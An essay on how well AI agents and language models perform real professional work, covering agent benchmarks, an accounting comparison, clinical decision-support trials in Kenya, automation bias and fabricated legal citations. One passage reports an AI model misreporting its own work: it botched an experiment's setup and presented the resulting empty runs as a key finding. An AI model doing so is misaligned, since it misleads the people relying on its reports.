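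To do this, a model needs software that lets it open files, run programs and see the results. A model with such software is called an agent, and the software is its harness. One test of agents, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks divided equally between law, investment banking and management consulting. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), the agent gets a request and a folder of work files and must produce something like a legal memo or a financial analysis, which the grader accepts or rejects as a whole. Other tests make the files harder to use. *ShellBench* (2026) mentions one with misleading records planted among the files and another with several historical versions of the same file.

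Early results on APEX-Agents were low. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* reports that in January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash led with 24% on the first attempt, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23%. GPT-5.2 also answered 94.8% of the questions correctly on Spain's four health exams from the same month. The two results concern different professions, but the exam score would not have suggested such a low score on APEX-Agents.

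Some of the difference between exam scores and performance at work follows from arithmetic. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task correctly is then pⁿ. A model that is right 97% of the time will score about 97% on an exam with 30 questions. On a task with 30 steps of the same difficulty, it will succeed about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). To succeed on 90% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.65% of the steps right.

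This formula usually underestimates the chance of success, mainly because mistakes can be fixed. If the model notices and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 97% and r at 80%, that is 99.4%, and the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 40% to 83%. Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. A model that makes no errors on half of its 30-step tasks and gets 94% of steps right on the rest also averages 97% per step, but completes about 58% of the tasks rather than 40%.

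Much depends on whether the model notices its mistakes. An accountant knows to look for an error when the two sides of a balance sheet don't match, but a figure taken from last year's version of a file can reach the final report unnoticed because it looks normal.

### Agents' Last Exam

The broadest test of this kind is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a team led from the University of California, Berkeley. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work done mainly on computers. More than 250 experts contributed, many by submitting projects they had already completed over days or weeks. Reviewers rejected tasks that were too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video, and tasks that nobody could check objectively, such as designing a game with monsters.

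The agent has up to five hours to complete each task on a virtual computer with the input files and software a professional would use. A program then compares its output with the expert's, which the agent never sees. In the most common form of marking, the output must first meet a basic condition, such as the file opening or the instructions for a cutting machine not causing a collision. The whole task scores zero if the output fails this check; otherwise, the program measures its quality. When a task needs a language model as judge, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall impression.

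Sun and colleagues keep about nine tenths of the tasks private to limit leakage into training data. Their results, published in June 2026, cover 152 public tasks in three overlapping sets. The table gives the share of tasks that earned full credit.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
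| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0% | 15.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0% | 7.2% |

The 2.6% in the hardest set is one task out of 38. The zeros around it deserve little weight, because low scores in that set are partly a matter of definition. Sun and colleagues describe the easiest set as work that current agents can partly complete and the hardest as work on which most of them fail.

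Scores were much higher with partial credit. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 out of 100 on the Near-Term tasks, though it got full credit on only 38.1% of them. An accountant with time to check a spreadsheet that is two thirds right may find it useful, but a client who receives it directly has to act on it without knowing which third is wrong.

GPT-5.4's results depended on the harness. It earned full credit on 7.2% of the tasks in Codex, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 20.5% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.5 varied less, from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, and Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model generally mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. Still, as with the symptom chatbots that Breda and colleagues tested, a firm couldn't have told from the underlying model's exam score which of these agents it was getting.

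Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and concluded that it mostly lacked knowledge of the field. In about three quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. Such systems do very well on knowledge exams, so the missing knowledge is most likely of a kind that exams seldom test, such as which program specialists use for a job and what they expect the finished file to contain. About a third of the public tasks mainly require software with a graphical interface, which agents often tried to avoid using by writing scripts.

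GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did better on business and legal tasks than on education tasks, scoring roughly 50% to 55% compared with less than 25%, averaged over harnesses. These scores include partial credit, so the share of legal tasks they completed perfectly was presumably lower.

The main results include no human score for comparison. The reference answers come from the experts' own projects, but another expert given the same files might also fall short of full credit. Models have also improved since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took a little over half the time. If difficulty using graphical software caused some of the failures, newer agents should do better.

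Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, make a different complaint in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They call it a mistake to choose a test's fields from an official list of occupations, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law and finance. Their objection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models. But neither test's overall average shows whether an agent can work alone in a given profession, since a law firm, for example, learns little from a figure that also includes chip design or farming.

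### A test with an employer's standards

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

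Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met, on average, 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

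While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report would have had no reason to suspect the setup. In the terms of the formula, GPT-6 Astra made one bad choice and then failed to repair it, despite the many empty runs.

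Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models, though, reached the level Epoch expects of an outside contractor on the data centre task. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

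Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A firm therefore probably could not replace human review by having a model check its own output, at least for work of this kind.

The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. The usual score did not show a difference that would matter to an employer, as was also the case for the two models that tied on Bedi and colleagues' original medical questions.

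Epoch's test is small, and its staff wrote the tasks, set the standard and graded the results by hand. Research and graphic design are also not licensed professions. Still, the standard is unusually meaningful because Epoch's managers apply it to people whose work they have to publish.

Models also do poorly on other tests with demanding standards. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which imitates projects lasting several weeks and places the relevant facts among thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, says that some of the criteria concern requirements hidden across the source files, so an agent can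 fail by never finding out what the client wanted. This resembles the problem of patients who leave out facts, but here the agent could find the facts by looking.

### Models against licensed accountants

None of those results include people doing the same tasks under the same conditions. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) does, and the people did poorly. It reports on 12 licensed accountants (CPAs) with an average of about five and a half years of experience, hired by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and test tasks. Each worked through four cases of closing a company's books at the end of a month, which meant finding the right numbers in its files, doing the calculations and producing a table of results.

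The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual scores ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
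|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Cost for each criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

This is the best evidence in office work that a model can do part of a licensed professional's job better than the professional, and the twenty perfect attempts are an encouraging sign that it can do so consistently.

Barton points out the study's limits. Mercor originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, so they had hidden requirements that built on one another, and missing a single number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to get only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, which they would normally rely on. The study therefore measured searching files and following detailed instructions, which models are especially good at, but not talking to clients or working out which questions to ask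 them.

All 12 accountants had passed the CPA exam, but they averaged only 37% on work from their own profession. Passing an exam evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on tasks like these for people either. It is reasonable to let those accountants practise because of everything else about their situation, including colleagues who would probably have caught the missing number.

Mercor benefits from attention to its tests, and Barton says the company considered withholding the results because people might misread them. Hong and colleagues also point out that developers might train models on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, which they compare to a school teaching to the SAT. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, but both are reasons to have an accounting firm run the same comparison on its own clients' books.

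### How quickly work performance is catching up

Eighteen months before Barton's study, the best models did worse than the average accountant on these accounting tasks. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and several recent models now score at or near 100%. But Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models in the study of altered Polish exams, still scores below the accountants' average.

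Agents have also improved quickly at freelance work, though from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even Claude Fable 5 therefore fell short on about five projects in six.

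GPT-4 passed the accounting exams in 2023, but a year later its successor, GPT-4o, could do almost none of Mercor's accounting tasks. By 2026 models could do this kind of accounting, so anyone who dismissed them in 2024 would have been wrong within about two years. This history counts against using an exam as the test of readiness, since a model could pass and be useless at the job. It is not evidence that models can't do the job now, which firms can check by looking at the work.

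Scores change so quickly that any single one is hard to rely on. Epoch's best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though the size of the jump is uncertain with so few tasks, and OpenAI's newer model didn't improve on its predecessor's 65%. A firm that tested an agent in the spring may be using outdated results by the autumn. Designers also replace tests that have become easy with harder ones, so an agent can score low on the newest benchmark and still do ordinary work well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who specialise in measurement, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track, those useful for AI research, are also getting harder to measure.

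Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, thinks simple errors no longer explain where the best models fall short. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses as its standard an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick says Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard, but still performs well below human level on some parts of many tasks. A legal filing with one invented citation can get a lawyer into trouble however good the rest of it is. The standard also deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A lawyer, for example, also has to persuade a nervous client to settle.

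An employer would naturally respond to such uneven ability by handing over one task at a time, as Epoch has begun to do. It dropped a basic charting task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. It didn't need to decide whether the model was qualified to be a researcher. A licence to practise, by contrast, would cover every task in the profession, including ones that nobody has tried the model on.

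## Using the model as a source of knowledge with a human who checks it

A licensing exam largely tests recall, which is the ability language models have most clearly shown. The most modest use of a model that passes one is to supply knowledge to a doctor or lawyer, who then makes the decision. Many writers who oppose autonomous practice recommend some version of this. This is safe only if the person notices when the model is wrong, and several studies have measured how often people do.

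### The argument for a reviewed knowledge tool

No doctor remembers every drug interaction, but a good model comes close. The doctor can press on a patient's abdomen and see the patient hesitate when the conversation turns to alcohol, which the model can't do. Each can therefore make up for the other's weaknesses. Patients can also sue the doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's licence, so the doctor has a strong reason to be careful.

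Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, defends this use on the website Science-Based Medicine. He thinks models are excellent at filling gaps in a doctor's knowledge but poor at making sense of incomplete, messy information, which experienced clinicians do well, so he wants a clinician involved every time. He also claims that models cannot really think, but his argument doesn't depend on this, and newer models' results on trick questions cast doubt on it. He adds that nobody is suggesting models should practise medicine, which overlooks the bill in Congress that would let them prescribe.

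Marc Succi, a physician who worked on Rao and colleagues' study of 21 models, would limit the tool further. He prefers to start with visit notes, summaries and billing, where a mistake might cost money but wouldn't hurt a patient. In the Medical Economics interview *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he urges much more caution about medication renewals and diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues, who oppose autonomous triage, say tools for clinicians are not their concern.

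Takahashi disagrees with Novella and would use models mainly to confirm decisions. A tool that only confirms decisions can reassure a doctor, but it can't supply anything the doctor didn't know. Most of the benefit and most of the danger arise when the model's answer differs from the doctor's, depending on whether the model is right. The doctor has to judge whether it is, often on a subject where they already needed help.

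### A button in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. In 2024 Penda added a button to its medical records software. Pressing it sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice, which the clinician could use or ignore.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had pressed a button to get the system's advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but in 115 consultations (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of these cases and partly adopted it in 42.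 They therefore adopted at least part of it in 58% of the cases where it was given, or 4.6% of all the consultations.

Follow-up reviews found that none of these patients had come to harm as a result, but 67 cases are too few to rule out occasional harm. If 4% of such cases led to harm, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no harm in 67 cases.

Clinicians ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In 362 consultations, they went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. In 118, they made a change that removed or reduced a risk. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

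The comparison is not quite a fair test of whether clinicians are worse than a coin toss at judging the model. The researchers audited the harmful advice they had classed as major and found that most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change of plan, so some of the difference may come from a reluctance to change plans. Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and one evaluator had contributed 10 of the 37.

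### The same clinics with automatic warnings

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever they finished a section of their notes, the model checked it in the background. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant there was advice they could choose to read. A red pop-up meant they had to acknowledge a warning before continuing, although they could still overrule it.

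Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the new version. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

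Going by the published figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the raters still found fault with about half of the treatment plans. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error (agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

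The tool made little difference at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, appointed an enthusiast at each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A clinic could therefore get almost nothing from a model with excellent exam scores if the staff ignored the model.

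Later in 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at the same clinics to test whether the tool helped patients get better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result tended to favour the tool, with estimates ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to 1 more.

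The trial had so few failures in either group that it could have missed a modest benefit. Many of the errors in the earlier study may also have been ones that patients recover from anyway. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Agweyu and colleagues also examined 1,000 red warnings. Physicians rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The physicians judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 warnings were not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to warnings that were.

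The Kenyan studies therefore support using the model as a knowledge tool with human review. At Penda, the model had the better plan more often than the clinician did, and patients missed out on better care when the clinician didn't follow it. Defenders of human review give a somewhat different reason for it, which is that an expert filters out the model's mistakes. Penda's clinical officers have less training than physicians, so how often the model has the better plan may differ elsewhere.

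### Why a doctor with a model can score below the model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. All 50 could use conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

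The pattern has continued since GPT-4. The generalists in Wu and colleagues' study also scored below many of the AI systems, even with help from a newer model.

These results count against the assumption that a person with a model must do better than either alone. But they do not test the main reason for involving a doctor, which is that a doctor can notice things nobody has recorded, such as a rash. The physicians had no chance to do so because the cases were in writing.

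*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a test somewhat closer to a real visit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. In some, the screen displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with this help and 62.3% without it.

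The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors without the tool could not look anything up, which probably made the tool seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool. Still, the tool clearly helped practising doctors who had to collect the facts themselves.

### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with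 deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Physicians offered model advice with errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower across all six, after adjustment. If the errors did not affect their scores on the three cases with sound advice, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did.

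However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the 14 points may be the benefit of good advice that the group given bad advice missed, so the trial can't show that bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that bad advice can do this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that incorrect AI recommendations pushed the participants' accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

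Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but they still miss too many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
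|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong nearly a third of the time, so the figures are a poor estimate of how often AI misleads radiologists at work. But they show that even very experienced readers can give up a judgement they would probably have got right.

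People can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake anyway. To separate such cases from the tool's influence, Cusacovich and colleagues had their tool generate suggestions in every consultation but display them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it submitted a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

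The 17-point difference is an estimate of automation bias, although with so few cases it could be due to chance. The 38.8% is as important, because the argument for review depends on people and models having different weaknesses, and on these difficult cases the doctors often made the tool's mistake on their own. Even a careful, independent reviewer can't catch an error they share with the model.

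Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist, and examines whether the chatbot influenced the doctors' notes. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot from those written without it, so the doctors evidently weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors, and the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

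### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can easily check the cases a model cites, because anyone can look up whether a court decision exists. Yet in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows how a mistake can get past several people. A lawyer used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. The official handling the dispute wrote that the brief had partly persuaded him, until he tried to read the cases. He ordered the firms to pay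 about $31,000.

A public database of such filings, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had passed 500 cases worldwide by late 2025. The count is little help in estimating how often lawyers make this mistake, since nobody knows how many use AI and check its work properly. But the cases do show that people don't always closely read a document they are answerable for, even with their income and reputation at stake.

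Courts also have a safeguard that clinics lack, since opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes in a brief and nobody has that job when a doctor approves a wrong dose. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions cited in the brief.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers can catch a model's errors only if they can still do the work themselves. Novella fears that doctors trained with AI may never learn to think like experts, and expects mediocre doctors to approve whatever the model produces while the best doctors improve. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, raises the same concern about trainees who use a model just to get answers, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys.

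The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same months. Spotting growths on a video is also quite different from weighing a model's written advice.

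Penda's clinicians seem to have moved in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. They may have, but because the warnings came from the model, they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger them. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without the tool.

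The timing of the two kinds of tool might explain the results. The colonoscopy software highlights a growth while the doctor is still looking, whereas Penda's tool gives feedback after the clinician has written something down. A person who must commit to an answer before getting feedback is in much the same position as a student with a good tutor. This explanation is speculative, since no study here compared the two arrangements.

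### How to make review catch more

This is a reason to have the professional judge first. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after the model's feedback. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so committing to a plan evidently didn't stop them from reconsidering.

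Forming a judgment before seeing the model's answer should particularly help doctors catch omissions, which make up most of the severe errors in models' advice. A doctor who reads a model's list of tests may not think of one it leaves out, but will see that it's missing if they have already put it on their own list.

The model's feedback has to arrive after the clinician has made a decision but before the patient has heard it. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Dealing with the feedback also takes time. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit lasted about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, although in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

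Showing sources makes an answer easier to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. Succi would like tools to explain their answers, but the same review finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. That is unsurprising if the model that made the mistake also writes the explanation. A link to the relevant page of a drug guideline is more useful because the doctor can read something the model didn't write. The software has to retrieve the actual page because, as Takahashi points out, models also invent references.

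Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases that matter most. Suppose a doctor has an hour to check 100 draft prescriptions, 10 of them for dangerous drugs. Equal attention would give each draft 36 seconds. If the doctor instead spends four minutes on each of those 10, the other 90 still get about 13 seconds each.

This depends on selecting the risky cases well, and the model's own assessment is not enough for that. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, 54% of those with a yellow one and 34% of those with a green one. The colours did help identify errors, but a clinic that reviewed only the red cases would have missed many. It would be safer to select cases by how much harm a mistake could do, and to add those where repeated runs of the model give different answers. Utah's trial of automated renewals varies the amount of review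 differently, by reducing it in stages.

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. In early tests, Penda's tool raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The alerts weren't unreasonable, but clinicians could not have acted on all of them, so Penda raised the threshold for red alerts before clinicians got used to dismissing them.

The last design tests the reviewers. A clinic could occasionally slip a draft with a known error into the queue, tell staff that it does this, and withdraw any planted draft they approve before it reaches a patient. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. The Pakistani trial shows that planted errors can measure how well doctors review advice. It is unknown whether regular tests would also make doctors more vigilant.

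Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red warnings each left unresolved, so someone who obeyed every warning, including the few bad ones, would have ranked first. A test with planted errors would avoid this flaw because it rewards clinicians for disagreeing with the model when it is wrong. The clinic would also have to count how often they reject good drafts, to keep them from rejecting everything.

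Such a test needs a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A test of that size can identify someone who isn't reading the drafts, but it is too small to rank two conscientious doctors.

### When review becomes a formality

Review is a formality if the reviewer would have approved the draft no matter what it said. Succi doubts that anyone can guarantee this never happens. He compares it to physicians already signing off on notes by nurse practitioners and trainees, which some do much more carefully than others. He thinks the care a doctor takes depends on how much legal risk they will accept.

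Legal risk is a weak incentive to check the model's work, though. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Lacey* faced plenty of it and still didn't properly check. Takahashi adds that a jury may punish a doctor for following an AI recommendation that turns out badly, or for overruling it. A doctor who expects blame either way has less reason to think hard about which choice is right.

Working conditions probably matter more. A doctor who has to approve 200 drafts an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to open the patient's record. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't discover what it left out, and one whose employer complains about every rejection will soon stop rejecting drafts. In such cases the reviewer's signature determines whom the patient can sue but doesn't make the treatment safer.

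The share of drafts that are harmful and reach patients is e × (1 − c), where e is the share of drafts that are harmful and c is the share of those that reviewers catch. In the first Kenyan study, e was 7.8% and c was 42%, which left 4.6%. Suppose a better model reduces e to 1%. Reviewers would rarely see a harmful draft, and might become so used to approving that c falls to 10%. Harmful drafts would then reach 0.9% of patients, but review would stop only one harmful draft for every 1,000 drafts checked. A clinic could justify review for a drug that can kill, but would find it hard to justify for a routine renewal if other patients had to wait longer to see the doctor.

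## The case for unsupervised practice and the evidence from clinics

Some physicians and investors argue for dropping human review well beyond routine renewals, because they think language models will soon do much of a doctor's thinking better with no doctor involved. Several studies from 2026 support parts of this argument, though most used recorded cases, and the patients in the others were carefully selected.

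### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make a prominent version of the argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August. They think models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because models are improving quickly, while doctors who rely on them may lose skills. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the group thinks AI will probably be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

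Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist who has advised the White House on health policy. His three co-authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, whom Advisory Board (2026) identifies as chief executive of Curai Health. At least one of the four therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

One argument for unsupervised practice is that it could widen access to care. The World Health Organization expects the world to be short of about 11 million health workers in 2030, and someone with no doctor gains nothing from a rule that a doctor must approve everything. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates medical technology, likewise argues in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) that autonomous tools should be compared with the care local patients get today, not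 with ideal care.

Whether a model should practise on its own can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people in a rural district fall ill and the only doctor has time to see 400 of them. Serious harm follows in 1% of the cases the doctor treats, 3% of those a model treats and 10% of those nobody treats. With only the doctor, 4 treated and 60 untreated patients come to serious harm, 64 in all. If the model treats everyone, the total is 30. The model would therefore prevent more than half of the harm, even though its patients are three times as likely to be harmed as the doctor's. In a city where all 1,000 could see a doctor, using the model instead would raise the total from 10 to 30.

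Even in the district, letting the model treat everyone is not the best option. About 22 people come to harm if the doctor keeps seeing 400 patients and the model treats the other 600. The doctor could instead spend the same hours checking the model's drafts. At 15 minutes a visit, 400 visits take 100 hours, enough to give each of 1,000 drafts six minutes. If the doctor catches half of the harmful drafts, 15 people come to harm. If the doctor catches fewer than about 27%, splitting the patients is safer. A shortage of doctors therefore does not by itself justify autonomy, because the best arrangement depends largely on how well the available doctors review drafts.

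The comparison should also include clinicians' own errors. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI tool.

The most contentious part of the essay is the claim that doctors who try to correct a superior model will probably make its results worse. Trials in which doctors using a model scored below the model alone support this claim. But review makes results worse only if the reviewer's changes introduce more harm than they remove, and a doctor can avoid that without being better than the model overall. A doctor who changes 20 of a model's 1,000 decisions, correcting 12 mistakes and spoiling 8 good decisions, leaves 4 fewer mistakes. A doctor who can see the patient may manage this by intervening only when the model has missed something visible. Doctors in the trials couldn't do this because they worked from written cases.

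Others disagree with Emanuel and colleagues about where AI-only care will end up. They cite the physician Robert Wachter, who expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte is probably right about people who have an emergency room nearby, but his objection has less force for those who don't.

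### Recorded cases on which AI beat doctors

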